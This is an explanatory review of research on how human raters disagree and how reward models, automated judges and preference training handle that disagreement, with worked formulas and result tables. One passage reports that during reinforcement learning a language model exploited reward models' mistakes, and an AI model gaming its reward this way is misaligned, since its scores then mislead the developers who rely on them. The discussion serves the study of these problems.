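### Adding anchors

Fang and colleagues add anchors, which are rough judgments of single replies as bad, normal or good. These labels record whether a reply's score reaches a lower threshold t1 and a higher threshold t2. Let z1 and z2 be the points on a standard normal curve that have below them the shares of judgments reaching t1 and t2. Then

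σ = (t2 - t1)/(z1 - z2)

μ = t1 + σz1

The shares of judgments above two thresholds are enough to determine a reply's mean and standard deviation. Suppose the thresholds on a five-point plausibility scale are 2 and 4. If 98% of judgments put a reply above 2 and only 2% put it above 4, the reply is middling, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.49. If the shares for another reply are 60% and 40%, its mean is still 3, but its standard deviation is 3.9 because its plausibility is contested.

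In simulations, models with anchors recovered the true means and spreads. One anchor label per reply was enough when the model could learn from many similar replies, because each simulated label came from the same distribution of opinions as the votes.

For the real datasets, Fang and colleagues took the anchors from existing AI systems. One source was Skywork, an existing reward model, and the others were two DeepSeek models that scored replies on six qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. The thresholds separated the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. These are accuracies on RewardBench for the smallest model they trained, Llama 3.2 1B:

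| Training data | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Mean and spread, no anchors | Anchors from Skywork | Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% |

Anchors helped on all four datasets, but the improvement varied widely. On PPE, anchors changed accuracy by no more than about two points. With an 8B model trained on HelpSteer2, RewardBench accuracy was 88.2% without anchors and 87.6% to 88.8% with them.

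Some of the improvement may come from copying a better judge. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, so its labels contain a lot of information about which replies are good. Training an ordinary reward model on the same extra labels would show how much the predicted spread contributes, but the published comparison doesn't include such a model.

The anchors also can't show how readers differ over a reply, because a single AI system gave each label, with no randomness in the DeepSeek scores. The votes in PersonalLLM came from ten reward models instead of people, and the researchers dropped evenly split pairs from every dataset. They did not test whether the predicted spread identifies contested replies. Anchors from several human raters, such as quick plausibility ratings of "bad", "normal" or "good", would fit the theory better.

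Even then, the spread would combine lasting differences between people with momentary changes in each person's judgment. To separate the two, developers would need some raters to judge the same item twice, as Saravanan and colleagues showed for votes.

Fang and colleagues also used the reward models trained on MultiPref to choose the best of up to 64 replies. A separate reward model, used as the standard of quality, scored the anchored models' choices higher, and ranking by a low quantile raised the scores further. In reinforcement learning, the language model soon exploited the mistakes of the reward models with hard labels and of those with a spread but no anchors. The anchored models were less vulnerable to this.

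### Scores from 1 to 9

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gets a distribution over scores from a language model without adding new parts to it. The method gives the model a prompt and a reply, takes the probabilities the model assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as the next token, and divides each by their total to get a probability for every score. The probability that reply A beats reply B is the sum of the probabilities of all score pairs in which A's score is higher. The final reward is the average score weighted by probability.

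A distribution over nine scores can have several peaks, and the paper presents this as a way to capture disagreement between raters. But its main experiments use pairs with a single recorded winner. The paper's analysis shows that each record pushes the winner's probability towards a score of 9 and the loser's towards 1, so a contested reply keeps a wide distribution only if similar replies sometimes win and sometimes lose.

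Even when the model learns from every vote, comparisons alone don't determine the shape of each reply's score distribution. If the vote is 60-40 for A over B, the loss is at its minimum when A gets a 9 with probability 60% and a 1 with probability 40%, while B always gets a 5, which makes A the contested reply. The loss is equally low when A always gets a 5, while B gets a 9 with probability 40% and a 1 with probability 60%, which makes B the contested reply.

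The paper adds quality labels that work much like anchors. A "bad" reply should score from 1 to 3, a "normal" one from 4 to 6 and a "good" one from 7 to 9. With these labels, a 32B model's average calibration error on RewardBench fell from 10.6% to 5.2%, so its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Replacing the new loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by one to two points across the benchmarks. These results support using the method to judge quality, but they don't show that a wide distribution means that people disagree, since the researchers did not compare the distributions with repeated human ratings.

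### Automated judges also pick winners

Developers often use a language model as a judge to compare chatbots. Zhang and colleagues gave such a judge the same test pairs, with ties allowed. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73% of the pairs on which raters agreed, 74% of the contested pairs and 76% of those with strong preferences both ways. On HelpSteer2, the corresponding shares were 65%, 57% and 65%. Picking a winner can be right even for a contested pair, which can have a three-to-one majority, but the judge's verdicts did little to distinguish the pairs that divided people from the rest.

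*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which used 25 human ratings per item, found that scores from reward models and automated judges matched average human ratings less well when raters disagreed. Part of this drop may be statistical, because replies that divide people tend to have middling average ratings, and correlations usually fall when the averages cover a narrower range.

A judge can also favour one way of handling an ambiguous request. Zhang and colleagues separated replies to underspecified prompts into those that asked the user to clarify and those that answered several possible readings. The judge gave the clarifying replies an average of 6.94 out of 10 and the others 8.48. A user might reasonably prefer an answer that covers several readings to another round of questions, and the two kinds of reply may not have been to the same prompts. Still, a chatbot that consistently asks for clarification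 would score worse on such a test, even when its question is a sensible response.

The researchers then used their five-score classifier to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on an automated judge. They read the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive. In 21 cases, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and the judge always preferred the reply that complied. Eight other prompts were underspecified. A chatbot had asked for clarification on six of these, and its reply lost on five of the six.

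## Can models predict how different people will judge?

A predicted spread of scores shows that readers will disagree about a reply, but not which readers will score it high or low. Of the five raters who scored Replies X and Y, two preferred X and two preferred Y. A model can learn to predict which raters would prefer which reply only from records that link every score to a rater.

Perspectivist annotation means keeping a record of each rater's label. Each record contains the item, an anonymous rater number and the label. Many datasets add the rater's age, gender or nationality, and some add a written reason for each label.

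In the weaker form of this approach, developers keep all the labels but combine them before training or testing. They can then change the aggregation rule, remove a careless rater or compare groups without collecting new labels. In the stronger form, a model predicts each rater's label, and researchers score each prediction against that label. The raters' labels for Reply X are 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1, so a model that predicted the mean of 3.4 for every rater would be off by at least 0.6 points each time.

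### Four ways to model a rater

Models of individual raters predate perspectivism. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, then uses those error rates to infer one true label per item. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews over 110 works and traces a shift from such methods to models that try to predict how raters differ.

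One design gives each rater a separate output head. A shared encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, h, and a small layer for rater j turns h into probabilities for that rater's labels. Training minimizes

sum over all recorded labels of -log p_j(label | h)

Every label helps train the encoder, but only rater j's labels train head j. The head for a rater who labeled 20 items therefore has little training data, and a new rater has no head.

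Rater embeddings let all raters share one output layer instead of having separate heads. The model learns a short list of numbers, e_j, for each rater, and the output layer combines it with the text to give p(label | h, e_j). The leniency shift in the mixed model for norming data works like an embedding with a single number. A longer embedding can also distinguish raters who are equally lenient on average but care about different things, for example when one cares about factual mistakes and another about changes of subject. This design can handle thousands of raters with few labels each.

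Many models also use partial pooling, which pulls the estimates for a rater towards those for the whole population when that rater has given few labels. This works well for people with typical views, but when someone has unusual views and has given few labels, the model will mostly predict the average person's judgments instead of theirs.

A third option is to group raters who agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measures how often each pair of raters agrees on the items both have labelled, corrects for chance, and uses a clustering algorithm to group similar raters. It then treats each cluster as one rater, whose labels are the majority labels within the cluster. In the paper's Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one of the 11 raters had labelled 46% of the texts and another only 4%. Grouping the raters into three clusters reduced this imbalance somewhat, but the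 smallest cluster still had labels for only 1,266 training texts, compared with 9,736 for the largest.

Belay and colleagues compared models trained on clusters of raters with models trained on single raters, using 15 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech. A vote among the cluster models beat a vote among the single-rater models on 11 of the 15. But they scored both votes against the majority label, so the result doesn't show that clusters preserve minority views. Some of the baselines were also weak. On the Nigerian Pidgin texts, the cluster models scored 51.4 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, while the single-rater models scored 24.0 and a model trained on majority labels scored 23.5. A program that always answered "negative" would score about 24, so the other two methods had apparently learned almost nothing.

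The last design applies directly to reward models. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses a method called low-rank reward modelling, which learns a few shared reward functions and gives each person a set of weights over them:

reward for person n = w_n1 V_1 + w_n2 V_2 + ... + w_nK V_K

Training fits the functions V and the weights w together, using the Bradley-Terry formula on comparisons labeled with a rater number. Suppose V_1 measures how well a reply fits the conversation and V_2 measures how accurate it is. Reply A fits well but contains a mistake, so its values are 2 and -1. Reply B has a value of 1 on both. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives A a reward of 1.4 and B a reward of 1, so the model predicts a 60% chance that this person prefers A. For someone with the weights reversed, the rewards are -0.4 and 1, and the chance is 20%. In practice, the learned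 functions rarely have such clear meanings.

Adding a person requires only K new weights, and Freedman cites work that estimates them from as few as ten comparisons. But the shared functions stay fixed, so the model can't represent something a newcomer cares about if none of those functions measures it. Freedman then lets a "jury" of these personal reward models vote on candidate replies. So far she has tested the system only on simulated people.

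### A competition to predict disagreement

The Learning With Disagreements competition, LeWiDi for short, tests such models on shared data. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe its third edition, which used four datasets:

| Dataset | What people judged | Items | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | How sarcastic a response is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
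| Irony | Whether an online reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 |
| Paraphrase | Whether two questions mean the same, from -5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| Inference | Whether a statement follows from a text | 500 | 4 |

None of them measures plausibility. The inference data, which come from VariErr, are the closest.

Teams could predict the spread of labels for each item, the label each rater gave, or both. For irony and inference, the organisers scored predicted spreads by adding up the differences between predicted and actual shares. If 60% of raters find a reply ironic and a model predicts 80%, the shares for "yes" and "no" are each off by 20 points, so the distance is 0.4. For the two rating scales, the organisers used the earth mover's distance. One response in the sarcasm data got ratings of 1, 1, 2 and 3. Predicting that everyone would give it a 2 results in a distance of 0.75,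 and predicting that everyone would give it a 6 results in 4.25.

For individual raters, the score was the share of wrong labels or, on the rating scales, the average distance from the rater's answer divided by the length of the scale. The baseline always gave the most common answer in the training data. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Dataset | Spread, best system | Spread, baseline | Individuals, best system | Individuals, baseline |
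|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

On sarcasm, the best system missed a rater's score by about 0.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. On irony, it got about 29% of individual labels wrong, compared with about 32% for the baseline, which ignores the text. No other team did significantly better than the baseline on irony. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of raters made the task hard.

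The systems did far better on the two datasets with only four raters, each of whom had labelled all 500 items. But the top three systems on both datasets used the raters' written explanations as input. An explanation can reveal the rater's label, so these results may not hold for data without explanations.

The overall winner, Opt-ICL, put as many of a rater's earlier labels as possible into a language model's prompt and asked it to predict that rater's label on a new item. The earlier labels helped a lot, but demographic details such as age and gender made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, however, found nationality and ethnicity useful.

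The top three teams all predicted individual labels first, then combined them to get the spread. A team that used no information about raters tied for first place on irony, so other methods can also predict the spread well.

Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new raters. The inference labels came from the first round of VariErr, before the raters reviewed their work, so a perfect score required predicting even the labels that the raters later rejected as errors.

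### People whose answers are hard to predict

Models of individual raters tend to be less accurate for people who differ from the majority, the group for whom they should be most useful. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets of people's ratings or yes-or-no answers on topics such as hate speech, politeness and emotion.

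They gave each rater a disagreement score, the average share of other raters who answered differently about the same text. For each standard deviation a rater's score was above the dataset's average, the mean squared error of the predictions rose by 2.5% of the squared length of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is an increase of 0.4, which would raise a typical error of one point to about 1.2 points.

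The disagreement score counts any difference as full disagreement. For Reply X, the rater who gave a 4 matched nobody and would score 100%, while the two who gave a 5 would score 75%, although a 4 is closer to the mean than a 5. A more serious problem is that careless raters also disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict random answers. The result could mean that models are biased towards popular opinions, as Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest, or that some of the dissenters were clicking at random.

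They advise dataset creators who want accurate models to write guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines could remove misunderstandings, but could also improve the score by suppressing the differences the models are supposed to learn.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared training methods on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the training posts. The researchers trained one classifier on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate head for each of the 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts.

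| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, contested posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

The last row covers posts on which raters split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Separate heads made the classifier less accurate on contested posts but less confident in its mistakes, which Muhumuza and colleagues describe as better calibration. To support that description, they would also need to show that the classifier stayed more confident when it was right. Averaging the heads lowers confidence by itself, because if one head assigns 95% probability to "hate speech" and another assigns 95% to "offensive", their average is split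 evenly between the two labels.

The experiment also didn't test how well each head predicted its own rater, which is the purpose of having separate heads. The researchers averaged all 106 heads into one answer and compared it with the majority label, so a head that correctly predicted its rater's minority view would have counted against the system. They acknowledge that averaging can hide minority predictions. The results are a good reason not to use separate heads to predict the majority label.

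### Careless raters, few labels and privacy

A model can accurately predict a rater who has no view on plausibility. Someone who gives every reply a 3 is perfectly predictable, and so is someone who always picks the reply on the left. A separate head or embedding for each rater would learn these habits easily. Developers therefore need to check raters with repeated and reordered items before modeling them.

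Raters' inconsistency also limits how accurate any model can be. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters changed their answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and each answer has the same chance of matching the rater's usual view. To repeat themselves 75% of the time, raters must give their usual answer about 85% of the time, since 0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.75. A model that always predicted each rater's usual answer would still get about 15% of the labels wrong.

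In HateXplain, raters highlighted the words that had led to their label. Among pairs of raters who split between "hate speech" and "offensive", 58% had more than half of their highlighted words in common. These pairs had probably read the post the same way but disagreed about where offensive language becomes hate speech. However, Muhumuza and colleagues can't tell lasting differences between raters from noise, because each post had only three raters and no items were repeated.

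Lowmanstone and colleagues expected models to predict less accurately for people who had given fewer ratings, but found no significant effect. They suggest that people who care about privacy may lose little by withholding data. The evidence is only a correlation, since they did not test the effect of removing a person's ratings. A model can also do well with little data by assuming that a person is like everyone else, which wouldn't help someone with unusual views.

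Perspectivist data can threaten raters' privacy even when their names are removed. The irony dataset in LeWiDi records each rater's gender, age, ethnicity and six other attributes. A long series of judgments could also reveal a person's politics or religion. Grouping raters by agreement requires only anonymous rater numbers. Developers can also publish labels without personal details, which would have reduced the LeWiDi winner's accuracy very little.

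### Asking language models how people will disagree

Most datasets have too few labels per item to train any of these models, so researchers have tried asking language models to predict disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, three questions about emotion, and the helpfulness of chatbot replies from HelpSteer2.

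The model predicted human answers in two ways. For a stated distribution, it estimated the percentage of people who would answer yes. For a sampled distribution, it gave the most likely human answer ten times, and the answers were counted. Stated distributions were closer than sampled ones to the actual share of people who answered yes in 92.5% of comparisons on random items and 98.3% on contested items. Sampling predicted the majority label better.

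The wording of the prompt explains much of this. If a model's best estimate is that 60% of people would say yes, and it is asked for the most likely answer, the correct response is "yes" every time, so sampling would put the share at 100%. The models that rated ProbCOPA's inferences also gave repeated answers of their own, so the narrow range of those answers doesn't show that they would fail to predict the spread of human answers if asked.

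Ni and colleagues also compared two kinds of model from the same families. One kind, which included DeepSeek-R1, had learned to reason on problems with checkable answers, while the other's training had relied on human feedback. On contested items, the reasoning models came closer to the human shares in only 18% of comparisons, and making them reason for longer rarely helped. The other models did better in 70% of comparisons when they wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. The researchers read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model had assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the other model had considered people's different backgrounds.

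Even the better methods were not very accurate. In the contested sets, the minority made up between a third and a half of the raters, so always predicting 50% would be off by at most 17 points. On contested chatbot replies, the best language model was off by 18 points on average. Small models trained on thousands of human labels were off by 9 to 11 points. But the small models may have predicted values near 50% for everything, because on random pairs of replies they could hardly tell which pairs people disagreed about.

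Averaging several predictions helps a little. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, used Qwen3-32B to generate ten predicted distributions of ratings for each item. On sarcasm, the average distance from the human ratings was 1.00 for a single prediction and 0.91 for the mean of all ten. They also tried a method used in mathematics, in which a language model judges the reasoning behind each prediction and picks the best one. The closest of the ten predictions had an average distance of 0.51, but the judge couldn't identify it, and its picks had an average distance of 1.01, about the same as a single prediction.

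Predicting individual raters' labels was even harder. On irony, Qwen3-32B got 43% of individual labels wrong on the first attempt, compared with 30% for a baseline that always predicted each rater's most frequent label.

### Plausible word senses in short stories

In 2026, SemEval, a long-running series of competitions on language tasks, included one on how plausible a word's meaning is in a story. The data came from *AmbiStory* (Gehring and Roth, 2025), whose stories are built around words with two distinct meanings. In one story, a couple who grow fruit are running out of it and go out "for a date". An ending in a supermarket favours the fruit meaning, while an ending in a restaurant favours the romantic one.

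Crowd workers wrote the ambiguous sentences and the endings, and GPT-4o wrote three opening sentences for each story. Other people saw a story with one of the two meanings and rated that meaning's plausibility from 1 to 5. Each of the 633 stories had three versions, one for each of its two endings and one with no ending. Pairing each version with both meanings gave 3,798 combinations, each with at least five ratings. Nobody rated two versions of the same story.

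About half of all ratings were 1 or 5, and only 15% were 3. When a story was ambiguous, the ratings for one meaning sometimes covered the whole scale. Comments from raters suggest that people often don't consider a rare meaning unless the story points to it. In a story about "lousy" hotel blankets, for example, all the raters gave "very bad" a 5, but those who rated "infested with lice" gave it a 2 or a 3.

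Systems had to give one score per item. The organisers measured how well these scores ranked the items by mean human rating, and what share of them fell within one standard deviation of the mean. The tolerance was never less than one point. Here is how the second measure treats two sets of ratings:

| Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Tolerance | Accepted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 2, 3 and 4 |
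| 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.4 | 0.49 | 1 | 3 and 4 |

A random guess is right 60% of the time on the contested item and 40% of the time on the other. The measure also counts the scores that four of the five raters gave the contested item as wrong, and counts 2 and 4, which nobody gave, as right. If we calculate the standard deviation by dividing by four instead of five, it rises to 2, and every score from 1 to 5 falls within the limits.

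A system that answers 3 both times gets a perfect score without detecting any disagreement. The earth mover's distance would distinguish the two cases, because a prediction that everyone answers 3 is 1.6 away from the contested ratings and 0.4 away from the others. A system that predicted the split correctly would have a distance of zero.

Under this lenient measure, always answering 4 was correct for 56% of items in Gehring and Roth's tests. The best language model they tried, DeepSeek-V3, reached 82%, and individual people about 89%. Wu, Markchom and Liang (2026), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, came ninth with GPT-4o, which was correct for 79%. They report an average error of 0.96 points on contested items (those with a standard deviation of at least 1) and 0.77 on the rest, though the measure allowed larger errors on contested items. A newer model, GPT-5.2, did no better than GPT-4o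 with the same prompt.

Wu and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a loss that ignored any error within the standard deviation of the human ratings. This improved its results during development but lowered its correlation with the mean ratings on the test set from 0.49 to 0.44.

In *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate the raters by training two small models to produce five scores per item instead of one. Accuracy fell for both models, while correlation with the mean ratings fell for one and rose for the other. They also treated five models as five raters and combined their scores, but none of the combinations beat GPT-4o alone on the test set. There is little reason to expect differences between models to match differences between people.

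### When AI judges replace human raters

A language model can estimate the average plausibility of a word's meaning almost as well as a person can. But suppose developers replace the five raters with a model, and it gives a 3 to the item that people rated 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. SemEval's measure would count that score as correct, and the training data would describe the item as moderately plausible, though only one of the five raters thought so. The usual automated judges of chatbot replies also lose information about disagreement, because they pick a winner about as often when people disagree about a pair of replies as when they agree.

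Developers could instead ask the judge what share of people would accept a reply, and send items with a predicted split to human raters. The evidence so far suggests that this would miss many contested items. When Ni and colleagues tested models on chatbot replies, the best model's predicted variance had a correlation of only 0.23 with the variance of human labels. The true relationship may be stronger, because each pair of replies had only a few raters, which made the human variance a noisy measure.

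Ni and colleagues warn against replacing human raters with reasoning models where disagreement matters. If developers use AI judges, they still need several people to rate a random sample of items, including items the judge labels clear. Otherwise, they can't tell how much disagreement the judge has missed.

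## How does aggregation change what the trained model does?

Most experiments so far tested reward models and classifiers, but developers also need to know whether the aggregation rule changes what a language model writes after training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, though with ratings of toxicity rather than plausibility.

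### Five versions of the same ratings

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and asked each to rate replies to five prompts about gender. There were 1,761 prompt-reply pairs. A language model without safety filtering wrote the replies, sometimes instructed to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that a reply was toxic, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and rated four other qualities in the same way. This gave 5,475 toxicity ratings, about three per reply. Across the five qualities, raters differed at least slightly on 85% of the replies.

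DPO learns from pairs of replies, so the researchers paired better-rated replies with worse-rated ones. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each of five versions of the toxicity data. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' replies from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The table shows the average fall in toxicity compared with the same models before this training. Ali and colleagues don't report how many training examples each version produced, so the number of labels is an estimate from the totals.

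| Version of the ratings | Labels | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to a point on the scale | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater per reply | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only replies with full consensus | about 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring consensus did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains meaningful information and that suppressing minority views makes training less effective.

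### Disagreement or more data?

The five versions also differ in size. Consensus keeps only about 15% of the replies, and it may keep an even smaller share of the training pairs, because a DPO pair needs two replies to the same prompt. If both replies must have unanimous ratings, and unanimity on one is independent of unanimity on the other, only about 2% of the possible pairs remain. A model trained on so few pairs might hardly change, regardless of how the raters judged the replies.

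Qwen3-14B, the largest of the seven models, answered 56.9% of 1,000 general-knowledge questions correctly before training, 51.4% after training on the consensus data, and 59.4% after training on every rating. The other six models showed no consistent pattern.

Majority voting has a different problem, since three raters using a five-point scale often have no majority. Suppose the five possible scores for a reply are chosen by 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of raters. Three raters will then give three different scores 34% of the time, and the "majority" label will be one of those scores picked at random. This may be why majority labels did little better than a single rater's scores.

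Training on the average rating for each reply achieved 85% of the improvement that came from replacing majority labels with every rating. Averaging, like majority voting, leaves one label per reply and keeps no record of disagreement, so most of the improvement did not depend on showing the model that people disagreed.

Averaging keeps information from all three raters about the typical view. Suppose one reply is one point more toxic than another on average, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. Comparing one random rating of each reply puts the two in the right order about 72% of the time, while comparing averages of three ratings does so about 85% of the time. Training on every rating can have a similar effect, because errors in single ratings partly cancel out over many examples. Ali and colleagues found no clear difference between averaging and keeping every rating.

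Another of their results suggests that the fall in toxicity is an imprecise measure of what models learned from the toxicity ratings. Models trained only on ratings of emotional awareness, meaning how well a reply takes account of the user's emotions, also became less toxic, by about 0.146. That was as large a fall as in models trained on toxicity judgments from one rater per reply. The size of the fall also depended on the training algorithm. With both sets of ratings combined, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt, lowered it by 0.020.

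Better evidence that raters' views affect the model comes from a comparison that used equal numbers of ratings from women and men. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Women had rated the replies as more toxic than men had, but this alone can't explain the result, because being stricter about every reply doesn't change which of two replies is rated better.

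### Five points, three points or two

Ali and colleagues also compared rating scales, keeping every rating. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with the three-point scale and 0.198 with the two-point scale. They report nearly identical p-values, about 0.014, for the five-point scale's advantage over each of the others. One of these is probably a misprint, because the five-point scale's advantage over the two-point scale is more than twice its advantage over the three-point scale.

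People rated replies only on the five-point scale. The researchers then made the shorter scales by merging "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", and for the two-point version they also dropped the neutral ratings. Merging also creates ties. A reply rated "disagree" for toxicity is worse than one rated "strongly disagree" on five points but equal to it on three, so the pair no longer shows which reply is better. The shorter scales therefore probably gave the models fewer pairs to learn from, as well as less detail. People might also have answered differently if they had seen only two or three options.

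All these results depend on GPT-4o-mini's scores. Ali and colleagues had two experts judge 50 replies, and the experts agreed with the automated scores 85% of the time, counting both toxicity and emotional awareness, which is reasonable support for an average over many replies. But the scores don't show whether people in the minority on a reply were happier with the trained model, or whether the model became less toxic by becoming bland. They also don't show how aggregation would affect plausibility, where a reply can improve for some readers while becoming harder for others to make sense of.

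### Training sets of equal size

To separate disagreement from the amount of data, researchers can compare training sets of the same size. Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026), in *RA-DPO*, did this with social media posts that six people had each labelled as sexist or not. Every training pair consisted of the two possible answers, with the majority's answer as the preferred one. These are the results for GPT-4o, scored mainly against majority labels:

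| Training pairs | Number | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.724 |
| Only posts with a three-to-three split | 665 | 0.653 |
| Unanimous posts | 554 | 0.800 |
| Unanimous posts | 1,661 | 0.821 |
| Half of the posts, those with most agreement | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| Half of the posts, at random | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| All posts | 5,536 | 0.821 |

Choosing the posts that people agreed about gave no significant advantage over choosing the same number at random. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two smaller models and a second dataset and got the same result. Unanimous posts also worked well for GPT-4o, and 554 of them were enough for most of the improvement. Requiring consensus therefore doesn't have to ruin training, so the poor consensus result in the toxicity experiment is more likely due to lost data.

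Training only on evenly split posts made GPT-4o worse than before. This is unsurprising, since neither answer to such a post has a majority, so the choice of preferred answer is arbitrary. The same posts did no harm when they made up 12% of the full dataset.

At small sizes, leaving out disagreement can itself lower a model's score. When Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 554 pairs, it scored 0.512 with randomly chosen unanimous posts and 0.543 with posts drawn from the whole dataset. The difference disappeared when they chose posts to keep the original mix of agreement and disagreement. A similar Qwen model showed no such difference.

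The researchers also replaced each majority label in the random sample of 554 with one random rater's label. This changed 17% of the labels but lowered Llama's score by only 1.7 points and Qwen's by 0.4. However, the untrained Llama model scored 0.604 once the researchers adjusted how readily it answered "yes". Much of what these small models learned may therefore have been how often to say "yes". A one-word answer about sexism is also much simpler than a chatbot's reply.

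*PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) gives another example of how easily the effect of more data can be confused with the effect of disagreement. Five people each chose one of four answers to 366 Indonesian questions about values. A model trained on the majority answers reached 65.1% accuracy, while one trained on a separate record for every vote reached 68.9%. Accuracy rose further, to 71.5%, after the researchers added copies of the records with the answers reordered. These copies contain no new opinions, though they can stop a model from favouring an answer because of its position.

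### How training narrows what a model writes

An average toxicity score can't show whether a model still produces the replies that a minority prefers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) called the loss of minority preferences "preference collapse", which can happen even when the reward model has learned the vote shares perfectly.

The reason lies in how reinforcement learning uses the rewards. If the penalty for moving away from the original model has strength β, the best solution is

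new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β)

Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, so the correct reward gap is 0.405. If these are the only two replies, the trained model writes A this often:

| β | A starts at 50% | A starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |

When the KL penalty is weak, a modest majority among raters becomes near-uniformity in the model's replies. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, and the model starts out writing each half the time. Even with soft labels, which give a reward gap of 0.405, a model trained with a β of 0.1 writes B only about once in 59 replies. Majority labels make this worse by widening the gap. At a gap of 1, the model writes B less than once in 20,000 replies.

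A strong penalty doesn't solve the problem either. At a β of 1, the model matches the raters only if it was equally likely to write either reply before training. The 2024 paper's proposed remedy is "matching regularization", which changes the penalty. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for entropy (the evenness of the model's choices) would work in this example. With a weight of 1, the probabilities become proportional to exp(reward), which gives 60% and 40% from any starting point. But a chatbot chooses among all possible strings of words, and the many that make no sense would need rewards low enough to keep all of them rare.

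Later work generally confirms that preference training reduces variety, though other kinds of training sometimes don't. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example replies) preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, for 40% to 79% of questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark, all the replies to a question had the same meaning. This isn't necessarily a fault, because TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy, and a model should keep giving the same answer if it is right.

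*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models' outputs can also vary more than the texts they are meant to imitate. Whether they vary too much or too little depends on the model and the dataset, and supervised fine-tuning can correct either problem.

### A preference for familiar text

Some of the narrowing may come from the raters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2025 finding that raters tend to favour replies to which an untuned language model assigns higher probability, even when the replies are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias.

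A slight bias among raters can have a large effect on the trained model. If 55% of raters prefer the more familiar of two equally good replies, the reward gap is 0.20. After training at a β of 0.1, a model that was equally likely to write either reply will write the familiar one 88% of the time. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the share remains 55%. Keeping every vote doesn't remove the bias either, because most of the raters contribute to it.

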